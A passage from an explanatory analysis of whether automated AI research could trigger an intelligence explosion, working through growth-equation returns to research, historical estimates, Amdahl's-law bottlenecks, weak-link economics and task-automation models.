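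Software improvements would then lower the cost, though perhaps not quickly. If efficiency doubles every six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the current rate, a thousandfold saving takes five years. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen faster, partly because hardware became cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 9 and 900 times a year, and at those rates a thousandfold saving takes about one to three years. An AI that could do all AI research, but only at enormous expense, could therefore exist for some time before it set off an intelligence explosion.

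The estimate also assigns all of the computing power to research. If customers and other uses took nine-tenths of it, 2 million automated researchers would be left, which is still hundreds of times the human staff, so the premise would easily hold. It would fail if each researcher also needed a thousand times as much computing power as estimated, because only 2,000 would be left.

Even a correct headcount could mislead. Aschenbrenner reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if extra researchers make so much difference, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories. Academics lack the laboratories' chips and much of their private knowledge, so their limited contribution may reflect the value of those resources more than the value of researchers. Automated researchers would have the private knowledge,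 but 20 million of them would have to share the same chips for their experiments, which is one of the limits on the loop itself.

### Whether the loop keeps going

Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Premise C depends on which effect is stronger. Progress speeds up if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before. The available estimates centre on values that would allow this, but they are very uncertain.

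Aschenbrenner argued more briefly that even if ideas get harder to find, a millionfold increase in research effort is far larger than past progress has needed, and it would be a strange coincidence if the increase were just enough to keep the pace unchanged. This is persuasive about the first burst of progress, but it doesn't show that the burst would last, and he conceded that such a one-time boost could not sustain itself indefinitely. Forethought gives an example in which it does not last. The first doubling of software takes a month, and each later one takes about a third longer than the one before. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year with no new chips. That would be remarkable but not an explosion, because the best AI systems perhaps improve that fast now through software, better chips and more spending together.

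The evidence for premise D is thinner. Laboratories must run experiments to find out which ideas work, and adding AI researchers doesn't add chips. Aschenbrenner regarded this as the most important bottleneck. His argument requires only that a million times as much research effort lets AI researchers use the chips ten times as effectively, by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and predicting results in advance. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They expect data to be a greater obstacle in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and costly, than in AI research, where an AI can quickly test its own changes.

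Time is a separate constraint, since training a leading model can take three months or more. A laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for instance, the laboratory could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for building a more capable model. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow steps would hold back progress.

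Software on a fixed set of chips has some physical limit, so progress will eventually slow. Premise E is that this limit lies far above human level. Forethought argues that humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. It also expects the first fully automated researchers to need far more computation for their training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave plenty of room for improvement. Both points make it unlikely that progress would stop just above human level, but neither shows how much research it would take to go much further. The *AI 2027* figures show how uncertain that amount is. For the last step in the table, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval runs from 2.4 years of unaided human research to a million years. The low end would take three and a half days at 250 times human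 speed, while the high end would take five centuries even at 2,000 times human speed.

### From AI research to the rest of the world

An AI system could become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changed. They think this could happen if AI surpasses people at optimising algorithms but lacks the data to surpass them in other practical work.

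Aschenbrenner largely assumed premise F. He expected superintelligence to solve robotics soon, make dramatic advances in other sciences within years and probably provide a decisive military advantage. Anthropic also expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science, but adds that no amount of intelligence can quickly discover what a drug does over decades of use. *AI 2027* has separate milestones for AI that is vastly better than humans at AI research and AI that is vastly better at everything, and the 95 years of human work in the table separate the two.

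The premise is much more secure for some abilities than for others. Where a computer can check an answer quickly, as in mathematics and most programming, the methods that make AI good at AI research should work too. Chan and colleagues list hacking among the fields where AI may become superhuman well before it is superhuman in general. AI is further from running a factory or designing a weapon that depends on laboratory trials. A dangerous system doesn't need every human skill, so success in only some fields could be enough for serious harm, though not for the dominance over everyone else described in the classical argument.

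Premise G concerns what people choose to do. Forethought describes only what would happen by default, if companies pursue their short-term interests and nobody coordinates, and says its report is partly meant to help people avoid that outcome. It also imagines governments alternating between alarm and relaxation, as they did with Covid lockdowns, which would keep progress roughly steady. Cunningham and colleagues note that regulation or slow adoption may keep humans doing research that AI could do.

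Competition makes a pause less likely. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to become the United States' most important national defence project, and a government that sees it that way is more likely to speed up the work than to stop it. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Without such verification, it sees little benefit in one company stopping, because that would only change who leads. Verification is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Governments might also not know that they had a decision to make, because companies use their newest systems internally first, and current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of those systems in AI research or don't specify what companies must report about it.

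## Whether research returns are high enough for progress to accelerate

Premise C of the automated-research argument is that better software will enlarge the automated workforce fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. To illustrate this, Forethought imagines a fixed stock of chips that can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. In this case, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

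Now suppose that the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and that each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

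### The growth equation

Economists describe the same process with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in productivity. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is research effort and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which software improves. The exponents are easier to understand after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate:

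growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce makes progress 41 per cent faster. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve. If β is 0, improvements get no harder, and a workforce of constant size produces exponential growth.

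As long as humans do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Progress by a constant workforce could then speed up only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and of industries from agriculture to semiconductors show no sign of this.

Full automation changes the condition. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

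growth rate of *A* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises as *A* rises if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. While humans still do part of the work, *E* grows more slowly than *A* and the feedback is weaker.

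The ratio *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Forethought's first example, where each doubling of quality takes three times as many papers as the last, *r* is about 0.6. In the second example, it is about 1.7.

Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the power of *A* in the equation for d*A*/d*t* after the substitution. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, but the two values can differ widely. For example, if λ is 2 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 4 and Ord's *r* is 2.5.

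### What the historical record gives for r

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubles every year and software efficiency doubles every eight months, *r* is 1.5. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of fields including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. They found that keeping progress at the same rate took more and more research.

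By itself, this finding shows only that β is above 0, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In the example with an *r* of 1.5, the number of researchers also has to double every year to keep software improving at a constant rate. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much improvement each doubling of effort brings.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried more elaborate statistical methods on chess programs and other software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises their results for software as an *r* of about 1.25. Forethought lists central estimates by Epoch AI, the research group to which Erdil and his co-authors belonged:

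- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem
- 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems

Erdil and colleagues are cautious about such figures. They often found that no measure of research effort explained the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that effort has no effect. Research presumably does have an effect, so it is more likely that the data are too poor to show it. Estimates of *r* from the same kind of data therefore deserve little confidence.

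Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise for AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The last interval is for language models, the most relevant of the three subfields, and is the only one entirely above 1. All three estimates use the same method and similar data, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

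Cunningham and colleagues apply the simple ratio to the leading AI laboratories and get a lower figure. They assume that software efficiency triples each year and that research inputs, mainly staff and computing power for experiments, also triple, which gives a return of 1. The table shows the return implied by each of the other published estimates of efficiency growth they list, if inputs still tripled. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

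| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Implied return |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining, used in their calculation) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

Depending on which published estimate of a single input is used, the estimated returns therefore fall well below the threshold or well above it. These returns are also for people and chips combined. But in a software intelligence explosion only the workforce grows, and Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower when only labour increases.

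### From returns to speed

To see how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

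4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is 512 times as good as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If *r* is instead 0.73, the bottom of the first of the three intervals, and β is still 1.01, λ is 0.74 and each doubling takes about 21 per cent longer than the last. After 17 months software has doubled only three times, and the pace has fallen by more than 40 per cent. The ninth doubling comes after about eight years.

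The next table compares these cases with three others. Each starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and runs for nine doublings.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for nine doublings | Final pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 | 11 times |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 21 | 6 times |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% | 33 | 1.6 times |
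| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 41 | the same |
| 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 121% | 97 | a fifth |

The third row uses the default exponents in *GATE*. Its *r* is only slightly lower than in the first row, but the acceleration is far weaker. Progress would take more than six years and about 41 doublings to reach ten times its initial pace, and software would by then have to be trillions of times as efficient as at the start. An *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the ratio of λ to β determines only whether progress accelerates, while how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them.

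The value of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other far more than they got in each other's way. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier studies that instead found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. The estimate of *r* may still be right, because when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of the two exponents, and many pairs fit equally well. The second row keeps the same ratio with a λ of 1, and the acceleration is still substantial, but it mostly disappears if λ is as low as *GATE* assumes.

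### Who counts as a researcher

Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field. This measure is imperfect because some of those people contribute nothing to progress at the frontier, and some useful ideas come from people outside the field. Language models, for example, depend on residual connections, a technique that came from image recognition.

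The choice of which researchers to count can change the answer. Suppose software efficiency doubles every eight months. If the number of authors in the field doubles every year, *r* is 1.5. If most of the useful ideas come from a wider scientific community that doubles every two years, *r* is 3. If nearly all of them come from a few company teams that double every six months, *r* is 0.75.

Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with other technologies. They write, in a passage quoted by Erdil and colleagues, that the falling price of light would otherwise have been an excellent case. They left it out because they did not know how to add up the research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which all contributed to the fall.

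Chan and colleagues accept that author counts could bias *r* in either direction, so the objection is a reason to widen the range of plausible values rather than lower it. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but they have released little of this information so far.

### Past gains that depended on more computing power

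A more damaging objection is that some software improvements may have depended on the rapid growth in computing power used for training that occurred at the same time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

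Gundlach and colleagues first took a small Transformer, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more computation the model needed each time to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together suggested that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times. Even after adding improvements they had not tested themselves, they could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold in small models.

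They compared the two designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation in use by 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and from dividing computing power better between model size and training data.

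If this is right, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms was the growing benefit of a few old ideas as laboratories bought more chips. On a fixed stock of chips, the switch to Transformers would have brought only a one-time gain. Estimates of *r* that credit all of the later growth to research would therefore be too high, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals the training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing until there are more chips.

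They reply that laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because the laboratories expected to train ever larger models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, or an AI system working for one, would have reason to look for methods that get more out of those chips. Academics with small budgets already do this to some extent.

The reply is plausible, but it depends on a kind of progress that has been slow so far. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, small models improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and had to extrapolate a long way to the models that matter. Their experiments make a high *r* less credible but do not show that it is below 1. They also suggest that most of a decade's progress came from two ideas, which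 is very little evidence for estimating a smooth rate of return.

### More researchers or better ones

The condition that *r* must exceed 1 assumes that research effort grows in proportion to *A*. This is easy to justify if *A* measures how efficiently a trained system runs, but the existing estimates of *r* for AI use training efficiency. More efficient training lets a laboratory train a more capable system with the same chips. It doesn't directly increase the number of researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable system is worth.

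Training efficiency and running efficiency have improved at similar rates where data exist for both. Forethought reports that image-recognition systems doubled their running efficiency about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and their training efficiency about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, training efficiency doubled roughly every eight months, while the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware became cheaper and profit margins fell. The similar rates make it less likely that using training efficiency has badly inflated *r*, though equal rates of improvement could still have required unequal amounts of research.

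A laboratory can also make AI models more efficient to train and to run at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues show that gains in running efficiency create a second feedback loop, which could push progress over the threshold even if the training loop alone fell short. Their only evidence on the current strength of this feedback suggests that it is weak. In an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

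The value of greater capability could matter even more. If *E* grows in proportion to *A*^*c* instead of *A*, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1/*c*. If each doubling of *A* multiplies effective research effort by 2.8, *c* is 1.5 and an *r* of 0.67 is enough. If it multiplies effort by only 1.4, *c* is 0.5 and *r* must be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect a high *c*, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ord similarly regards models based on efficiency as something of a lower bound, because an AI could always choose to improve its intelligence instead. But a system can gain abilities that do little for research, so *c* could be below 1.

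Most estimates of *r* also leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as further training on particular tasks and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single techniques often had the same effect in particular domains as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. Including these improvements would raise the measured growth of *A* and therefore *r*. But *r* would rise by less than the gains alone suggest if the count of researchers also left out the people who produced them. A technique that works only once also can't sustain acceleration, however large its effect.

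### Beyond the range of the data

Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked models like the growth equation against growth of a few per cent a year. The equation has not been tested in conditions as extreme as an intelligence explosion. Full automation could increase the workforce ten-thousandfold, from about 2,000 people to 20 million automated researchers. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 implies that progress would then be about 400,000 times as fast. Software would first double in half a minute instead of 4.5 months, which is absurd because nobody can finish a useful experiment in half a minute.

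Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting their calculation at today's pace, which assumes that the first 20 million automated researchers achieve no more than the present human staff. This starting point is cautious, but they then assume that every later doubling of the workforce has the full effect suggested by the historical data. One would expect extra researchers to add least when there are already 20 million. If λ fell from 1.40 to 0.9 at that size and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take longer than the last. The historical estimates make acceleration after full automation a serious possibility, but they come from human research communities thousands of times smaller than the automated workforce the argument applies them to.

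## Why steady progress could produce a sudden acceleration at full automation

The condition that *r* must exceed 1 assumes that AI already does all of AI research. Until then, people do part of the work, and their part can limit the overall speed. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, and AI takes over the tasks that filled 90 of them and does them 100 times as fast. The AI's part now takes 0.9 days, but the researcher's part still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is only about nine times as fast as before.

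The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of research work that AI does, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and *s* is how many times faster AI does it. The figures in the table are calculated from this formula, not observed.

| Share of work automated (*f*) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
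|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

When AI does half the work, its speed hardly matters. When it does everything, its speed is all that matters.

Research could speed up suddenly even if AI takes over the work at a steady rate. Suppose AI always works 100 times as fast as people and takes over another tenth of the original work each year. Research would be about nine times as fast as at the start after nine years, and 100 times as fast after ten.

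The example depends on the last tenth being as easy to automate as the others. If AI instead automates half of the remaining human work each year, the speed-up after each of the first six years is about 2, 4, 7, 14, 24 and 39, which is very rapid progress but without a sudden jump in any single year.

### When the loop begins to accelerate

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs every task in a fixed amount. For example, writing code faster doesn't help if nobody has decided which experiment to run. Tasks like these are strong complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the others contribute.

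Economists often make a milder assumption, called Cobb-Douglas, in which the contributions of different tasks multiply. If AI does half the tasks 100 times as fast, research becomes 10 times as fast (100^0.5) instead of twice as fast. A laboratory might achieve this speedup if it could make up for scarce human judgement by trying many more ideas.

Under Cobb-Douglas, acceleration can begin before full automation. If the human staff stays the same size and AI does a share *f* of the work, research effort grows in proportion to *A*^*f*, where *A* is the quality of the software. The growth equation then gives:

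growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ*f* − β)

Progress accelerates once *f* exceeds β/λ, which is 1/*r*. This formula gives a threshold of about 0.72 if *r* is 1.39, the value that follows from averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and 0.8 if *r* is 1.25. If *r* is below 1, even full automation isn't enough.

The acceleration is weak just above the threshold and strengthens gradually, with no jump when the last task is automated. With the same estimates of λ and β, each doubling of software quality takes 93 per cent as long as the previous one when AI does 80 per cent of the work, 84 per cent as long when it does 90 per cent, and 76 per cent as long at full automation.

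If tasks are strong complements, the threshold moves to full automation, or very close to it. In the table's case where AI does 99 per cent of the work 100 times as fast as people, the AI's tasks and the human tasks take about equal time, so making the AI 1 per cent faster speeds up research by only half a per cent. For progress to accelerate with an *r* of 1.39, a 1 per cent improvement in software has to raise research effort by about 0.72 per cent. If software improvements speed up the AI's tasks in proportion, progress would have stopped accelerating when AI became about 39 times as fast as people. With 90 per cent of the work automated, it would have stopped when AI was between three and four times as fast, and only full automation removes the limit.

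Actual research probably lies between these cases. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks need fixed proportions and 1 under Cobb-Douglas. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for research effort at any value in between and uses 0.61 as its central figure. The next table applies the formula to a laboratory with 2,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 20 million automated ones, which is the number Chan and colleagues estimate is possible. Each entry is calculated from the formula and shows research effort as a multiple of what the humans could supply alone.

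| Share of tasks AI can do | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | In between (σ = 0.61) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 200 |
| 90% | 10 | 315 | 5,500 |
| 99% | 100 | 7,800 | 9,600 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With fixed proportions, 99 per cent of the increase comes from automating the last 1 per cent of tasks. In the middle column, most of it comes as automation rises from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks, so research effort could still rise suddenly, but before full automation. Progress would speed up by less than these multiples, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83, a range too wide to tell which column is closest to the truth.

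### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied economic growth theory to Good's intelligence explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says the 2017 paper's simplest model works much like the growth equation and produces an explosion only if returns are increasing.

Dividing the work into tasks makes the condition harder to meet. Tadepalli explains that Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation because of the Baumol effect. As machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that have not improved make up a growing share of the total cost, until they limit how fast overall progress can go.

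Two of the three have since developed the idea separately. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs (roughly *f*), its productivity at them (roughly *s*) and the strength of the bottlenecks (roughly σ).

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the remaining human tasks to weak links in a chain. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

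Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for this pattern in the history of the American economy. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's model forecasts that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

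Such dates depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over new tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a faster scenario of theirs in which annual economic growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Forecasts for the whole economy don't apply directly to AI research, which involves far fewer kinds of work. The weak-link mechanism applies to both, but the last tasks in AI research could be automated decades sooner.

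### How fast automation could overcome the bottleneck

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI improves software, helps to design better chips and produces income that pays for more of both. Under Cobb-Douglas, growth becomes explosive once AI can do 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. This figure is far below 72 per cent because the model lets the stock of chips grow. Chip research has also had much weaker diminishing returns than other research, so automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

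In a simple simulation, they combine full automation of software research with 5 per cent automation elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. This could take many decades if the feedback were only just strong enough. They point out that the 13 per cent threshold and the six-year figure both leave out bottlenecks, which they consider important. If tasks are complements, each additional AI worker is less useful than the last, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". But they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this effect.

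Chan and colleagues cite this result when they say that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. They describe the evidence as indirect, and add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow progress. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the citation is not independent support for the result. The result shows that fast automation could overcome the bottleneck, but not that automation will be that fast.

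### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli tries to estimate whether it will be. He separates two kinds of progress that the standard growth equation combines. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Writing better code at the same cost counts as a gain in efficiency, since AI could already write code.

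In the standard equation, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one, but Tadepalli's model includes some tasks that no number of AI workers can do.

If a laboratory's chips and human staff are fixed, neither efficiency nor capability gains can sustain an explosion alone. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so a laboratory with 100 people and computing power worth 1,000 researchers can never have the equivalent of more than 1,100 researchers, however many tasks its AI can do.

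Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of *r*, and progress keeps accelerating if and only if both exceed 1. The efficiency version applies to the supply of automated labour. The capability version applies to the most that the laboratory could achieve with unlimited AI labour, a limit set by the human tasks.

In this model, people always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. This differs substantially from the view that acceleration has to wait for full automation. It also replaces a question about a distant endpoint with one about how fast people's share shrinks, which researchers can try to measure now.

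To measure it, Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days. He uses the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much research work consists of tasks longer than any given length. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do.

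At the recent pace, five doublings would take less than two years and leave people with about 1 per cent of their present tasks. Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of the growth in the horizon to software, so with a fixed stock of chips the five doublings would take nearly four years unless progress sped up.

He puts the capability version of *r* at 3.45 and the efficiency version at 1.07. He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. The results were:

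- Both versions exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases.
- Only capability was high enough in 37 per cent.
- Only efficiency was high enough in 7 per cent.
- Neither was high enough in the remaining 7 per cent.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose and the data are poor. His more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of cases. If that is right, the cost of running AI is a more likely obstacle than the last tasks left to humans.

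The capability estimate is uncertain because it treats length as the only source of a task's difficulty and assumes that the pattern in METR's tests holds for all of a laboratory's work. Deciding which problem is worth a year of a team's time may be hard for reasons that have little to do with how long the decision takes. The estimate also depends on the spread of task lengths. At the low end of his range for that spread, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work, so it would take about 13 doublings, not five, to leave people with 1 per cent.

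The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

### Whether the last tasks will resist

The main objection to a sudden acceleration is that choosing problems and judging results may remain hard to automate for years. As AI takes over coding and routine experiments, people would move to these tasks and do more of them. The pace of research would rise gradually and then level off. If these two tasks take up a tenth of a researcher's time now, research could become at most ten times as fast under the assumptions of Amdahl's law.

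AI has much less feedback to train on for choosing research projects than for writing code. It can learn quickly whether its code runs, but a laboratory may need months to learn whether it chose the right project. The need for judgment also grows with the amount of work produced. If AI produces a hundred times as many results and people still have to check them, the human share of the work could rise even while AI improves.

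But a long delay would not make the eventual change gentler, because AI would probably keep getting faster at the rest of the work while people did the last tenth. If AI is 10 times as fast as people when it takes over that tenth, research goes from about 5 times its original speed to 10 times. If AI is 1,000 times as fast by then, research goes from about 10 times its original speed to 1,000 times. The objection is therefore strong evidence against an early acceleration, but it does not show that a later one would be gradual.

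The reply to the objection is that AI could master the last tasks quickly. The same general system writes code, reads papers and analyses data, so one improvement can help with many tasks at once. AI also might not need to match the best human judgement if it can test many more ideas, although that requires computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Improvements have therefore become more useful over time, as one would expect if AI is removing bottlenecks.

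None of this is direct evidence about the last tasks to be automated. Anthropic estimated that AI did about a quarter of its research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, but that estimate doesn't measure how hard the final tenth will be to automate. Progress would accelerate abruptly at the very end only if the remaining tasks severely limited the rest of the research and AI mastered them all within a short time. The first condition is plausible. The second is less plausible if the remaining tasks are difficult for different reasons, because after a breakthrough in one, the others would still limit progress.

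### Growth spurts

Even if progress begins to accelerate without more people or chips, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will very probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will likely produce temporary "growth spurts".

One cause is a bottleneck in the product of the research rather than in the research work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Further progress then depends on the process that AI cannot improve.

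The other cause is a limit on how much improvement is possible. If the routines that perform calculations on a chip already achieve half of the chip's maximum performance, AI can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much more. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where a laboratory can check an improvement with few resources, for example in the code that runs a finished model. They expect smaller gains from new model architectures, which take more resources to test.

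A different model, by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, compares AI research to picking apples. AI workers are abundant but can reach only to a certain height, so they would quickly strip the lower branches, and further progress would depend on AI learning to reach higher. Each new ability would bring a burst of discoveries. These bursts could merge into sustained acceleration if the abilities arrive in quick succession rather than years apart.

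During a spurt, a laboratory's rate of progress could rise and meet the mathematical condition for self-sustaining acceleration, just as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion. To tell the two apart, the laboratory would have to track which kinds of algorithm AI was improving, how close each kind was to its limit, and whether AI had begun to speed up work on the kinds holding back the rest.

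## Compute and data as limits on automated research

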